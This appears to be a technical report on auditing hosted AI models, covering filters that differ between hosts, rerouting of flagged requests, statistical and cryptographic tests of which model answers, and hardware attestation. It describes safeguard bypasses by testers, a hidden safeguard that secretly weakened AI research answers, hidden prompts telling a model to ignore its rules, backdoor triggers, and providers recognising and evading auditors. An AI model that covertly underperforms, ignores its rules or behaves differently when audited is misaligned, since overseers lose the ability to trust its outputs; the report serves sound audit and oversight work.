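xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, adding checks on edits and setting up a monitoring team that works around the clock. The published text told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or the media, as Newsday reported. An auditor of political bias would want to include those lines in the test, and can now compare them with later versions. Publication does not prove that the bot runs the published text, however, and a person who can bypass review may be able to bypass publication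 too. The May change was conspicuous enough for users to notice quickly. A subtler instruction, such as one to favour a particular company's products, might have lasted much longer.

### Different filters for the same model

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. Abraham and Bucknall found that Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not have. Microsoft says the filter checks prompts and answers for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and blocks those above a set severity level. It also looks for jailbreaks in prompts and for protected text or code in answers. Microsoft trained and tested the classifiers for the four main categories in eight languages and warns that their quality may vary in others. An auditor who tests only in English therefore learns little about how well the filter works in Polish.

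OpenAI's API has its own checks. For example, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to some models when it detects suspicious cybersecurity activity. A test through either route therefore measures the model together with that company's safeguards.

If both companies run equivalent copies of the model, the rate of harmful answers on OpenAI's API is still an upper limit for Azure, just as the rate in a test without safeguards is an upper limit for the protected system. This limit does not hold for hacking requests if Azure lacks OpenAI's own checks. Azure's filter can only add refusals, so OpenAI's rate of refusing harmless requests is the lowest that Azure users should expect.

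Azure has no single rate because customers can adjust its filter. Turning the filter off completely requires special approval, according to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site. Microsoft suggests confirming that the filter is active by sending a prompt that should trigger it. This check would reveal a filter that someone had switched off, but not how many harmful requests get through.

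Filters can also differ between hosts because an update reaches them at different times. Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology filter rules to let through more harmless requests, and released the new version in its own apps and API on 6 August 2026. Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services were to follow later. Until they did, how often biology questions were wrongly blocked under the same model name depended on where the customer had bought access.

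### Flagged requests that go to another model

When a provider reroutes a request, a different set of weights produces the answer. OpenAI adopted rerouting for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it launched in February 2026 without full API access. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that classifiers look for suspicious hacking activity and send high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. At first, only a test version of the command-line tool notified users of the switch, although API request logs showed which model answered.

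OpenAI initially applied these checks to whole accounts and planned to move to individual requests in most cases. Under account-level checks, an auditor who sends hundreds of hacking tasks may look like an attacker and be rerouted to GPT-5.2, and so end up testing the wrong model. Verified access for security professionals would avoid the rerouting, but the auditor would no longer see what ordinary customers get.

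For Fable 5, the treatment of a flagged request depends on the product. In Anthropic's apps, an Opus model answers by default and a notice names it. Through the API, the customer gets a refusal unless they have set up a fallback model. The system card shows how this can affect a score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that a model carries out through a command line:

| Configuration | Score |
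|---|---|
| Mythos 5, without Fable 5's filters | 88.0% |
| Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 taking over in 20.9% of attempts | 84.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% |

The 84.3% score comes from two models and a filter working together. An API customer with no fallback would get refusals on the flagged attempts, which would limit the score to at most 79.1%. If Fable 5 matched Mythos 5's 88% on the remaining attempts, the score would be about 70%. The effect varies by task, so no single correction works for every test. On SWE-bench Pro, another programming benchmark, the two versions scored 80.3% and 80%.

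The order of the questions can affect the results too. After one fallback, the API may send later turns of the same conversation straight to the substitute for about an hour, and the apps stay on Opus until the user switches back. An auditor who asks fifty questions in one conversation could therefore end up testing Opus on most of them. If the substitute is overloaded, the API returns a refusal instead, so the results also depend on how busy the service is.

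The substitute also varies by model and topic. By September 2026, Fable 5's flagged biology requests went to Opus 5 and its flagged hacking requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5 also sends flagged biology requests to Opus 5, while Opus 5 has no biology fallback. API customers can specify the substitutes themselves, and UK AISI's evaluation software supports this. An auditor who specifies the substitutes and records which model wrote each answer can report results for each model separately.

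Such records would not have revealed a safeguard that Anthropic launched with Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to the original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), the safeguard applied to requests for help building frontier language models and would be invisible to users. Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic could weaken the answers by altering the prompt, adding numbers that steer the model's internal values, or applying a small set of extra weights. An auditor measuring Fable 5's skill at AI research might have received deliberately weakened answers under the correct model name and concluded that the underlying model was less capable than it was. After AI researchers objected, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and it revised the card on 11 June.

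Another model may also do part of the work even when no filter has flagged anything. According to InfoQ, users complained that Claude Code sent tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in detailed logs.

### Filters that change after the test

On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended the model. Anthropic brought it back on 1 July with a new cybersecurity filter. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the filter blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. Results from testing the model without filters still held. However, Fable 5's Terminal-Bench score might have fallen, since more attempts could end in a fallback or a refusal, and earlier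 tests of its resistance to attack applied only to the old filter.

Tests of the June filter show why such results should state which version was tested. UK AISI got around the launch version for single questions within a few hours, and after about two more days its attacks sometimes worked for several steps of a longer task. Another tester, Trajectory Labs, had developed an attack on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. An attack on one version therefore suggests that the next may also be vulnerable, but does not show how hard the next will be to break.

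Trajectory Labs carried out that attack on Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, and most of the other outside testers also used this substitute. Anthropic used a similar one for its public bug bounty, where about 100,000 attempts produced two successful attacks, each limited to one task. Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards were not identical to Fable 5's, because one part is specific to each model. An auditor who applies these results to Fable 5 must trust that the substitute was close enough.

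### Proof that a filter ran

A user normally has to take the provider's word that a filter checked an answer. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to prove it for AI agents. The developer places a public filter inside a wrapper program that handles everything going into and out of the agent, including its tool calls. The wrapper runs in a trusted execution environment, which records a hash of the wrapper's code before the developer loads the private agent. For each answer, the hardware signs a statement containing that hash and a hash of the request and answer. The user computes both hashes and checks the signature. If the hashes match and the signature is valid, the answer came through the published wrapper. The developer does not have to reveal the agent's prompts.

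Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's cloud. They simulated a developer who altered the filter's code, the signed statement or the answer, and the checks caught all 210 attempts. Running the agent and filter this way took 34% longer on average. The server cost about 18 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one, mainly because the secure environment needed more memory.

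The proof shows that the filter's code ran, but the filter may still work poorly. Llama Guard 3, one of the filters in the experiment, caught only 54% of unsafe content. If it caught the same share of the invented provider's 100 harmful answers, 46 would reach users, and the compliance rate would be 4.6% instead of 1%. Each of those 46 could carry a valid proof. A dishonest developer could study the public filter and design an agent that gets more harmful answers past it. An agent that can run commands inside the secure environment might also bypass the filter, so Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the private part to prompts.

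The experiment also ran its filter model, Llama Guard, outside the secure hardware. The wrapper sent text to Llama Guard through OpenRouter, so the proof covered the code that made the call but not the model weights used to classify the text. Jin and colleagues let users decide whether to trust such outside services. Running the filter model inside the secure environment would remove that dependence but require more powerful hardware.

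The proof is most useful to an auditor who has measured how often the filter fails. The auditor can publish that failure rate with the wrapper's hash, and users can check that their answers passed through the same code. But the rate applies only if users' requests resemble those in the test and the agent has not been designed to defeat the filter.

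## Testing and re-running served outputs

A signed statement that a filter ran requires the provider to use secure hardware. Without such hardware, an auditor can still compare the provider's answers statistically with answers from a copy of the evaluated model, or repeat the provider's computation on that copy. The provider can also attach a mathematical proof that particular weights produced an answer. Each of these methods needs a trustworthy reference, such as a faithful copy of the model or a published commitment to its weights.

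### Statistical tests through the public interface

The same model gives varying answers to the same prompt, so a single mismatch shows little. The auditor has to compare how often each answer appears. Let P(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the evaluated model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and Q(*y* | *x*) the same probability for the served model. The test decides between two hypotheses:

H₀: Q(*y* | *x*) = P(*y* | *x*) for every prompt *x*

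H₁: Q(*y* | *x*) ≠ P(*y* | *x*) for at least one prompt *x*

A false alarm occurs when the auditor rejects H₀ although nothing has changed. The auditor sets the false alarm rate in advance, usually at 5%. The test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. If the power is 10%, nine out of ten dishonest providers will pass, so a pass means little unless the auditor knows the power.

In 2024 Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed Model Equality Testing, which measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions where they match. It then computes:

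MMD² = average similarity of two reference answers + average similarity of two served answers − 2 × average similarity of one reference and one served answer

Suppose the answers are single words, and the evaluated model says "yes" 80% of the time while the served model says it 60% of the time. Two answers from the evaluated model match with probability 0.68, two from the served model with probability 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.56. MMD² is therefore 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. It would be zero for identical models, but an estimate from a small sample can be this large by chance, so the auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates MMD² each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original estimate, the auditor rejects H₀.

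*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi et al., 2025) tried this test on simulated providers that secretly served 8-bit copies. For smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20% and was often near 5%, the rate at which it would flag an honest provider. It did better with larger models, but only if the provider used the copy for most requests. When 20% of the answers came from the copy, the power fell to about 5%.

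Other text-based methods did no better at detecting 8-bit copies. Classifiers trained to tell a model's answers from those of its 8-bit copy were right about half the time, the same as guessing, although earlier work had reached about 98% accuracy at telling different models apart. Models asked to identify themselves gave at most their family and developer, and a system prompt could usually make them give a false name.

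*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that needs only one served answer per prompt. The auditor also generates 100 answers to each prompt with the reference model. Answers score higher when their tokens rank further down the reference model's list of likely tokens. The auditor then calculates *r*, the share of reference answers that score lower than the served one, breaking ties at random. If the models are the same, *r* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the served model picks unlikely tokens more often than the reference model, the values of *r* cluster near 1.

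After *n* prompts, the auditor sorts the shares from lowest to highest and measures how far they are from being evenly spread:

ω² = 1/(12*n*) + the sum over *i* of ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎)²

Here *r*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th lowest share, and (2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) is where it would lie if the shares were evenly spaced. The auditor rejects H₀ if an ω² at least this large would occur less than 5% of the time with identical models.

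Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests using 100 served answers for each. They varied the share of answers that came from a compressed copy between 0% and 100%, and averaged each test's power over that range.

| Copy | Rank-based test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 64.2% | 62.5% |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 39.2% | 21.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 13.2% | 15.8% |
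| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 4.9% | 9.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 4.9% | 4.3% |

Neither test detects 8-bit copies well. That may matter little for a safety audit, since Kaya found no significant change in compliance with harmful requests at 8 bits. Both tests were far better at detecting a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its rules. The rank-based test's average power for detecting that prompt was 86 to 90%.

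The prompts in these experiments came mostly from ordinary conversations. A safety filter rarely acts on such prompts, so the provider in the invented example could remove its filter and still pass. An auditor who wants to check refusals has to include harmful requests.

### False alarms and missing references

An honest provider can fail these tests because of harmless differences. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same models on a different type of chip, the rank-based test raised an alarm 6 to 9% of the time and Model Equality Testing 8 to 14%, both above the intended 5%. Model Equality Testing also flagged Hugging Face's Mistral service in every trial because it left out a space at the start of each answer. When the researchers restored the space, the alarm rate fell to 21%.

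Repeating a test makes false alarms more likely. An auditor who tests an honest provider every week at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A stricter level reduces false alarms but also reduces the test's power, so a sensible response to a first alarm is to repeat the test with new prompts.

*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to distinguish model substitution from honest differences in configuration. A changed temperature or default prompt tends to shift all of a provider's answers a little, while occasional substitution produces a few answers that are very unlikely under the claimed model. The method looks for these unlikely answers. On real services and artificial mixtures, it detected low rates of substitution without flagging honest providers too often.

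All of these tests require a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders cannot get if the developer keeps the weights secret. *KBF* (2026) instead uses the developer's official service as the reference and checks whether resellers match it by comparing the limits of what the models know. It caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and wrongly flagged none of the 16 honest controls, though with so few controls the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%. The method also cannot show whether the official service has changed since the audit, because it takes that service as the standard.

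The choice of prompts can matter more than their number. *Trust from afar*, a study presented at ICML in 2026, treated auditing as a series of challenges to a small model, GPT-2. One dishonest set-up switched models when it detected the expected challenges, which were made of repeated tokens. It passed those, but a single challenge that mixed several kinds of prompt exposed it. A model with a hidden trigger passed every ordinary set of prompts, but one prompt designed to find such triggers revealed it. Auditors do not usually know what to look for, however, and the study concludes that no statistical test alone can rule out that a provider switched models during the audit.

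### Re-running an answer with the same random numbers

An auditor who has the weights can check each token of an answer. *DiFR*, by Karvonen and colleagues, describes Token-DiFR, a method that removes most of the randomness from this check. Many inference engines choose a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. An auditor who knows the seed can recreate these numbers.

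The auditor sends a prompt with a seed and receives an answer. The auditor then feeds the prompt and the whole answer into the trusted copy, which computes the scores for every position in one pass. This is often three to five times faster than writing the answer was. For each token, the auditor calculates:

δ = (ℓ[t̂] + *T* · g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t*] + *T* · g[t*])

Here ℓ is a token's score, g its random number and *T* the temperature. The provider returned token t*, while t̂ has the highest total on the trusted copy. If they are the same token, δ is zero. In this invented case, the trusted copy would pick "can":

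| Token | Score | Random number | Total at *T* = 1 | δ if the provider returned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0 |
| will | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| cannot | −1.0 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 2.8 |

Rounding differences between two chips could explain a δ of 0.2 but probably not one of 2.8. The auditor caps extreme values of δ, averages δ over many tokens, and compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs, where over 98% of tokens typically match exactly.

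Karvonen and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a batch of tokens from a faulty set-up scores higher than a batch from an honest one. An AUC of 0.5 means the method does no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of three models, with honest runs from two types of chip.

| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
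|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.9993 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

The AUC for 4-bit weights exceeds 0.999 within 300 tokens, a few paragraphs of text. AUC is not quite an error rate, though, and counting only thresholds with at most 1% false alarms lowers the figure at 300 tokens to 0.977. It then takes 1,000 tokens to reach 1.000.

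Differences between chips explain the weak result for temperature. Honest runs on Nvidia's A100 and H200 chips differed enough to hide such a small change. When the provider and the auditor used the same chips and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. For the two smaller models, mixing hardware made almost no difference.

The auditor must also decide which runs count as honest. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a second inference engine with the correct weights and settings differed from the reference about as much as an 8-bit cache did. Karvonen and colleagues did not include that engine in the honest group. An auditor who included it would also have had to accept the 8-bit cache.

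A simpler check, which doesn't use the seed, measures only how likely the answer's tokens were on average. A provider can defeat it by adjusting the temperature of a 4-bit copy until the average matches. In an experiment, this adjustment left the simpler check performing close to chance, but Token-DiFR still detected the copy because the seed determines which token should appear at each position.

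Providers rarely let customers control the random numbers this precisely. A temperature of zero uses no random numbers, so an auditor can check any public host of an open model if the host's terms allow it. Karvonen and colleagues did this in November 2025 with five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit format it advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template, which probably explains much of their difference. The method detected a different configuration but could not show whether its answers were worse.

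### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

Activation-DiFR needs far fewer tokens because it compares the model's activations, the thousands of internal numbers computed for each token. Sending all of them would take too much data, so the provider multiplies the list *a* by a random matrix *P* that both sides know and sends the result, a short fingerprint *f* = *Pa*. The auditor does the same multiplication with the trusted copy's activations and measures the distance between the two fingerprints. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so very different activations usually give very different fingerprints. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999.

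This method does not need a shared seed, but the provider has to change its software to produce the fingerprints. The fingerprints show only that the right model processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A provider could write an answer with another model, run the finished text through the right one and send genuine fingerprints. It would have to pay to run both models, which removes most of the financial motive, but a provider that wanted to insert propaganda or weaken the answers might accept that cost. Using Token-DiFR as well would make this substitution much harder.

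### Reproducing every bit

Because Token-DiFR tolerates small numerical differences, a provider could hide changes within that tolerance. Cankaya proposes removing the tolerance by recomputing the provider's results exactly. For each sampled answer, the provider must record the chip model, the served weights, the software versions (including any custom kernels), the batch size at each step, and how it divided the work among chips, separately for reading the prompt and writing the answer.

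If the engine processes some prompts while generating other answers in the same batch, the record must also include each request's stage and length. Instead of storing all the internal values, the provider can hash the final ones from a long answer, since a numerical difference at almost any earlier step would change those final values. The auditor then recomputes the hash and checks whether it matches.

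An auditor could do this on the same type of chip. Cankaya also wrote an emulator, a program that imitates the rounding of Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. In tests on Qwen3-4B, a small model, the emulator matched every value from the A100, L40, L40S and H100 chips for one of the model's two main kinds of block, at input lengths of up to 8,000 tokens. For the other kind, the attention block, it matched all 71 million values in a test with 4,000 tokens. It also reproduced an A100's full pass through the model.

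The one known mismatch occurred on the H100 with an input of 100 tokens, where Nvidia's software selected a proprietary kernel that the emulator does not model, and 37.9% of the values in that step differed. The emulator does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading systems, or chips from makers other than Nvidia. Exact recomputation also fails if the engine uses one of the few kernels that add numbers in an unpredictable order.

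Without the emulator or matching chips, an auditor can detect only large changes. When Cankaya replayed runs on a different type of chip, switching between two 4-bit formats changed the results over 20 times as much as switching chips did, but changing the batch size made no detectable difference. An auditor using the wrong chip would therefore miss extra requests that a provider secretly processed in the same batch.

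Exact recomputation still depends on the provider's records. A match shows that the recorded input, weights and software produce the recorded output, but not that a user received that output. The recorded input must include the system prompt. If a filter decided whether the user saw the answer, the auditor must also re-run the filter.

### How many answers to check

Checking every answer would double much of the provider's work, but a random sample can be enough. Let *s* be the share of requests that get another model, *d* the chance that a check detects it, and *k* the number of checks. If the checks are independent:

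chance of at least one detection = 1 − (1 − *sd*)^*k*

Suppose a provider answers 1% of requests with a different model, and checking one of those requests reveals the substitution 90% of the time. Each check of a random request then has a 0.9% chance of finding a substitution and a 99.1% chance of missing or not encountering one. After 332 checks, the chance of having found none is 0.991^332, or just under 5%, so the auditor has just over a 95% chance of finding at least one. The auditor needs the same number of checks whether the provider serves a million requests or a billion, as long as the sample is random.

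The formula does not account for false alarms. If the check also flags 1% of honest answers, the auditor can expect about three correct alarms and three false ones among the 332. Exact recomputation avoids this problem if the records are correct. For methods that allow for numerical noise, the auditor needs to follow up each alarm with a larger test.

Cankaya estimates that rechecking 3,200 requests of average length on a large model would keep about three server processors busy for a day, and at least thirty if they had to emulate the chips' rounding. That sample would give a 96% chance of catching a provider that misreports 0.1% of its records, assuming checks never miss a misreported record.

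Even a small share of substitutions can matter if the provider chooses which requests they affect. If the provider in the invented example skipped the filter for a random 1% of all requests, the compliance rate would rise only from 1% to 1.09%. But if harmful requests were 0.1% of all traffic and the provider skipped the filter for exactly those, the rate would rise to the bare model's 10%, and 332 random checks would have only a 26% chance of finding a case. An auditor concerned about harmful requests should therefore draw a separate random sample of them.

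### When the provider recognises the auditor

The figure of 332 checks holds only if the checked requests are as likely as other users' requests to go to a different model. A provider that recognises the auditor can send all of the auditor's requests to the evaluated model. Then *s* is zero for those requests, and the auditor has no chance of detecting a substitution, however many requests it sends. If the provider recognises only 90% of the auditor's requests, the auditor needs about 3,330 checks.

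Audits can be easy to recognise. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider could compare incoming prompts with known benchmark questions, or look for prompts that someone sends repeatedly. The account name or internet address may also identify the auditor. A provider could defeat spot checks at a temperature of zero by serving the right model only at that setting. Automatic safeguards such as OpenAI's account-level checks can also reroute an auditor, even if the provider isn't trying to detect audits.

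Zhu and colleagues reduce the risk that a provider will recognize test prompts by sending each prompt once and taking prompts from real conversations. They did not test their method against a provider that knew how it worked, and such a provider might reroute the prompts most likely to reveal a substitution. Test prompts that contain harmful requests are also harder to disguise as ordinary traffic.

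A stronger defence is for the auditor to choose the sample after the provider has answered. The provider records every request and answer and publishes a hash of the records. The auditor then draws some requests at random and re-runs them, when the provider can no longer change how it treated them. The auditor no longer needs to look like an ordinary user, but has to trust that the records are complete and has to see some users' conversations.

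### How a provider can prove an answer

If every answer came with a proof of how it was computed, it would no longer matter whether the provider recognised the auditor. The provider first publishes a commitment, which, like a hash, fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer, it then produces a proof that a stated calculation on those weights and the prompt gives that answer. The proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing else about the weights.

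Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Suppose a provider claims that the product of matrices A and B is C. The checker can pick a random list of numbers *r* and test whether A(B*r*) equals C*r*. Take these matrices, where the last number in C should be 50:

A = [1, 2; 3, 4]   B = [5, 6; 7, 8]   C = [19, 22; 43, 51]

With *r* = (1, 3), A(B*r*) is (85, 193) but C*r* is (85, 196), so the claim is false. For matrices with thousands of rows, this check takes thousands of times less work than multiplying them. A provider that knew *r* in advance could design an error that passes the check, so proof systems often compute the random numbers from a hash of what the provider has already committed to. Real systems use more complex checks that also cover the steps between multiplications and don't require the checker to have the weights.

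The time needed to prove a model's output has fallen sharply. Karvonen and colleagues cited systems that took hundreds or thousands of seconds for one token or one pass through a model. In November 2026, Anthropic and academic and industry partners released a prototype called FlashProve, described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). In the same month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presented a system that proves longer answers.

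| System | Model | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|
| zkTorch | Llama-2-7B | 2,646 seconds per token |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | 803 seconds per pass, plus 986 to commit to the weights |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion weights) | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, on average |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |

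According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), the VerInf figure comes from Anthropic's technical report. The systems ran on different hardware, so the table shows only the scale of the improvement. Progress is also uneven. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured 526 seconds for 16 tokens of GPT-2 Large, a far smaller model, using another system on ordinary processors.

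Proving an answer still takes far more compute than serving it. FlashProve needs about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove tokens as its own engine takes to compute them, and Solberg puts the price of a proof at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. A provider might therefore prove only a random sample of its answers, chosen by someone else after it has served them.

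Checking a proof takes less computation than producing one. A FlashProve proof is about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor can verify it in about 20 seconds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that needs much less computation because it checks only part of the model's calculation. The provider commits to all the intermediate values, which takes 5.8 milliseconds for Llama-2-7B, and then reveals those along one path through the network. The same paper measured 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. This method reveals some weights, and one check could miss an error elsewhere in the network.

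### What the proof leaves to trust

FlashProve and Sable prove different statements. According to Solberg, FlashProve by default checks one token, the most likely next token after the given text. An optional setting checks every token but applies a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and an answer that the provider has cut short still passes. Sable checks every token, the sampling and the point where the answer ends. But it is not zero-knowledge and would leak secret weights after about 20,000 proofs, so it suits open models. FlashProve hides the weights but handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than many conversations contain.

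Both systems also require a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, because ordinary rounding would make the result depend on the chip and the batch. Sable's version has the same most likely token as the original Qwen2.5-32B at only 86.3% of positions. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary answers matched FlashProve's version at every token. A provider therefore can't add proofs to its existing service without changing the model it serves. The auditor has to test the whole-number version, since its refusals may differ from the original's, as those of other compressed copies do.

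If the auditor does test that version, proofs can link the result to later answers. The auditor checks that the test answers came from the committed weights and includes the commitment in the report. A user whose answer verifies against the same commitment then knows that the evaluated weights produced it. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, calls proving which model version is running technically feasible and commercially useful. However, FlashProve's commitment covers about 16 million requests, after which the provider has to make a new one and the auditor needs evidence that the new commitment covers the same weights.

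The proof covers only the model's calculation, so a safety filter would need a separate proof. The checker also needs the full prompt, which is a problem if the provider keeps its system prompt secret. Someone also has to trust the software that verifies the proof. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm the protocol's security. They do not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the fast program people would normally use all agree, but the slower Lean verifier gave the same answers as the fast program on every test proof.

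Cryptography can also certify a misleading test result. Some systems prove that a secret model reaches a certain accuracy on an audit dataset. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a provider could exploit such systems by manipulating the training data. The manipulated model had a certified accuracy of over 99% on the audit dataset but scored below 30% on new examples of the same kind. The proof was valid, and an auditor could have confirmed that users got exactly the certified model, but the certified accuracy was almost useless for predicting how well the model would perform for them.

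Luck and colleagues propose a protocol and prove that it resists such attacks. If the provider commits to the weights before the auditor draws the test questions at random, it can no longer train the model on those questions. A dataset reused across audits loses this protection once the provider has seen it.

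## Attestation by secure hardware

With the newest systems, FlashProve and Sable, proving a model's output with cryptography takes roughly 40 to 90 times as much compute as producing it, and older systems need far more. Secure hardware can show which software a server has loaded with a few percent more compute. But an auditor who relies on it has to trust the company that made the chip and the people who can physically reach the machine. The hardware provides a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the computer with encrypted memory that even the machine's administrator should not be able to read or alter. Through remote attestation, the TEE shows someone elsewhere which software it has loaded.

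### How remote attestation works

The procedure begins when the machine starts. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) describes a device with three layers of software. A program in read-only memory computes a hash of the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, before running it, and the bootloader then hashes the core of the operating system before running that. Engineers call these hashes measurements. Because each layer measures the next one before starting it, an altered operating system cannot falsify its own measurement. Nothing measures the program in read-only memory, so everyone has to trust it.

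The hardware then signs the measurements with a private key that ordinary software cannot read. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* explains that the company fuses such a key into each of its secure GPUs during manufacture. The signed statement can also include data from the software inside the TEE, such as a public key that the software has just generated.

Next, a verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with reference values, the measurements that approved software should produce. The verifier must also check that the statement is recent. Otherwise the host could change the software and keep presenting an old statement.

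If everything matches, the user's device accepts the result and encrypts the request with the TEE's public key. Only the TEE that generated this key can decrypt the request, so the host cannot show the user a valid attestation and then have another machine process the request.

Suppose the auditor in the invented example tests the model and its filter as one package inside a TEE, and publishes the package's measurement next to the 1% result. When the provider installs a new filter on 1 April, the measurement changes. If a customer's software accepts only the audited measurement, it will not connect. The customer then knows that the audit no longer applies, even if the provider doesn't announce the change.

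### The roles in RFC 9334

RFC 9334, by Birkholz and colleagues, defines seven roles in attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, published it as an informational document, not a formal standard. The roles could apply to a hosted model as follows.

| Role | Task | Who would fill it for a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Measures its software and signs the evidence | The server that runs the model |
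| Endorser | Vouches that the hardware measures and signs securely | Chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | Chip maker for firmware, provider or auditor for the serving software |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the expected measurements | Chip maker, cloud company, outside firm or the user |
| Verifier owner | Sets the rules for that comparison | Whoever runs the verifier |
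| Relying party | Decides whether to go ahead | The user's device, or a developer about to release its weights to a host |
| Relying party owner | Sets the rules for that decision | The user's employer, or the maker of the app |

The same party can hold several roles. NVIDIA makes the GPU, supplies the reference values for it, and runs both the service that verifies its attestations and the one that reports whether its certificates are still valid. This is convenient for customers, but one dishonest or compromised company could approve a machine it should reject.

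An auditor gains most by becoming the reference value provider for the serving software, because a matching measurement then means that the server has loaded the software the auditor tested. If the AI provider supplies the reference values instead, it can change the software, publish a new measurement and pass every check.

Birkholz and colleagues also describe two routes for the evidence. In the passport model, the server sends its evidence to a verifier and gets back a result that it can show to many users. In the background-check model, the user receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier. A passport saves work when a service has millions of users, but all those users depend on the verifier that issued it. With a background check, sceptical users can choose a verifier they trust or run one themselves.

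### Attestable Audits

Attestation can also cover the evaluation itself. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design for cases where the developer will not reveal its weights and the auditor will not reveal its questions. Each of its three protocols runs in a fresh TEE, which starts from a public software image, generates a key pair, and attests to both the image and the public key. The other parties check this attestation before they send anything, and encrypt what they send so that only the TEE can read it.

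The first protocol, *prepare*, is optional and produces a smaller copy of the model. The developer sends the encrypted model M to the TEE, which decrypts it, makes a quantised copy, M_q, and hashes both. The TEE then returns the encrypted copy to the developer and publishes a signed statement that M_q came from M, identifying each by its hash.

In the *audit* protocol, the developer uploads the model and the auditor uploads the test code and questions. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox so malicious code from either party cannot interfere with the measurements. It then publishes a single overall result, R, and an attestation that links R to the hashes of the model and the test. The attestation goes into a transparency log, a public record where later changes can be detected. According to the paper's text, the attestation covers R, but the pseudocode signs only the hashes and publishes R separately.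 A working system would also have to sign R; otherwise, someone could attach a better score to a genuine attestation.

The *inference* protocol serves users. The TEE downloads the earlier attestations and includes them in its own. When the provider loads a model, the TEE hashes it and shuts down if the hash does not match the one in the attestations. The user then sends an encrypted prompt and receives an answer with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and R. If the answer is harmful, the user can show this statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

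The TEE computes the hash from the weights it is about to run, so a host cannot display the hash of one model while running another. The design also hides the auditor's questions from the provider. The public cannot read them either, so users have to rely on the auditor, and the regulator who agreed to the test, to judge whether a good score is meaningful.

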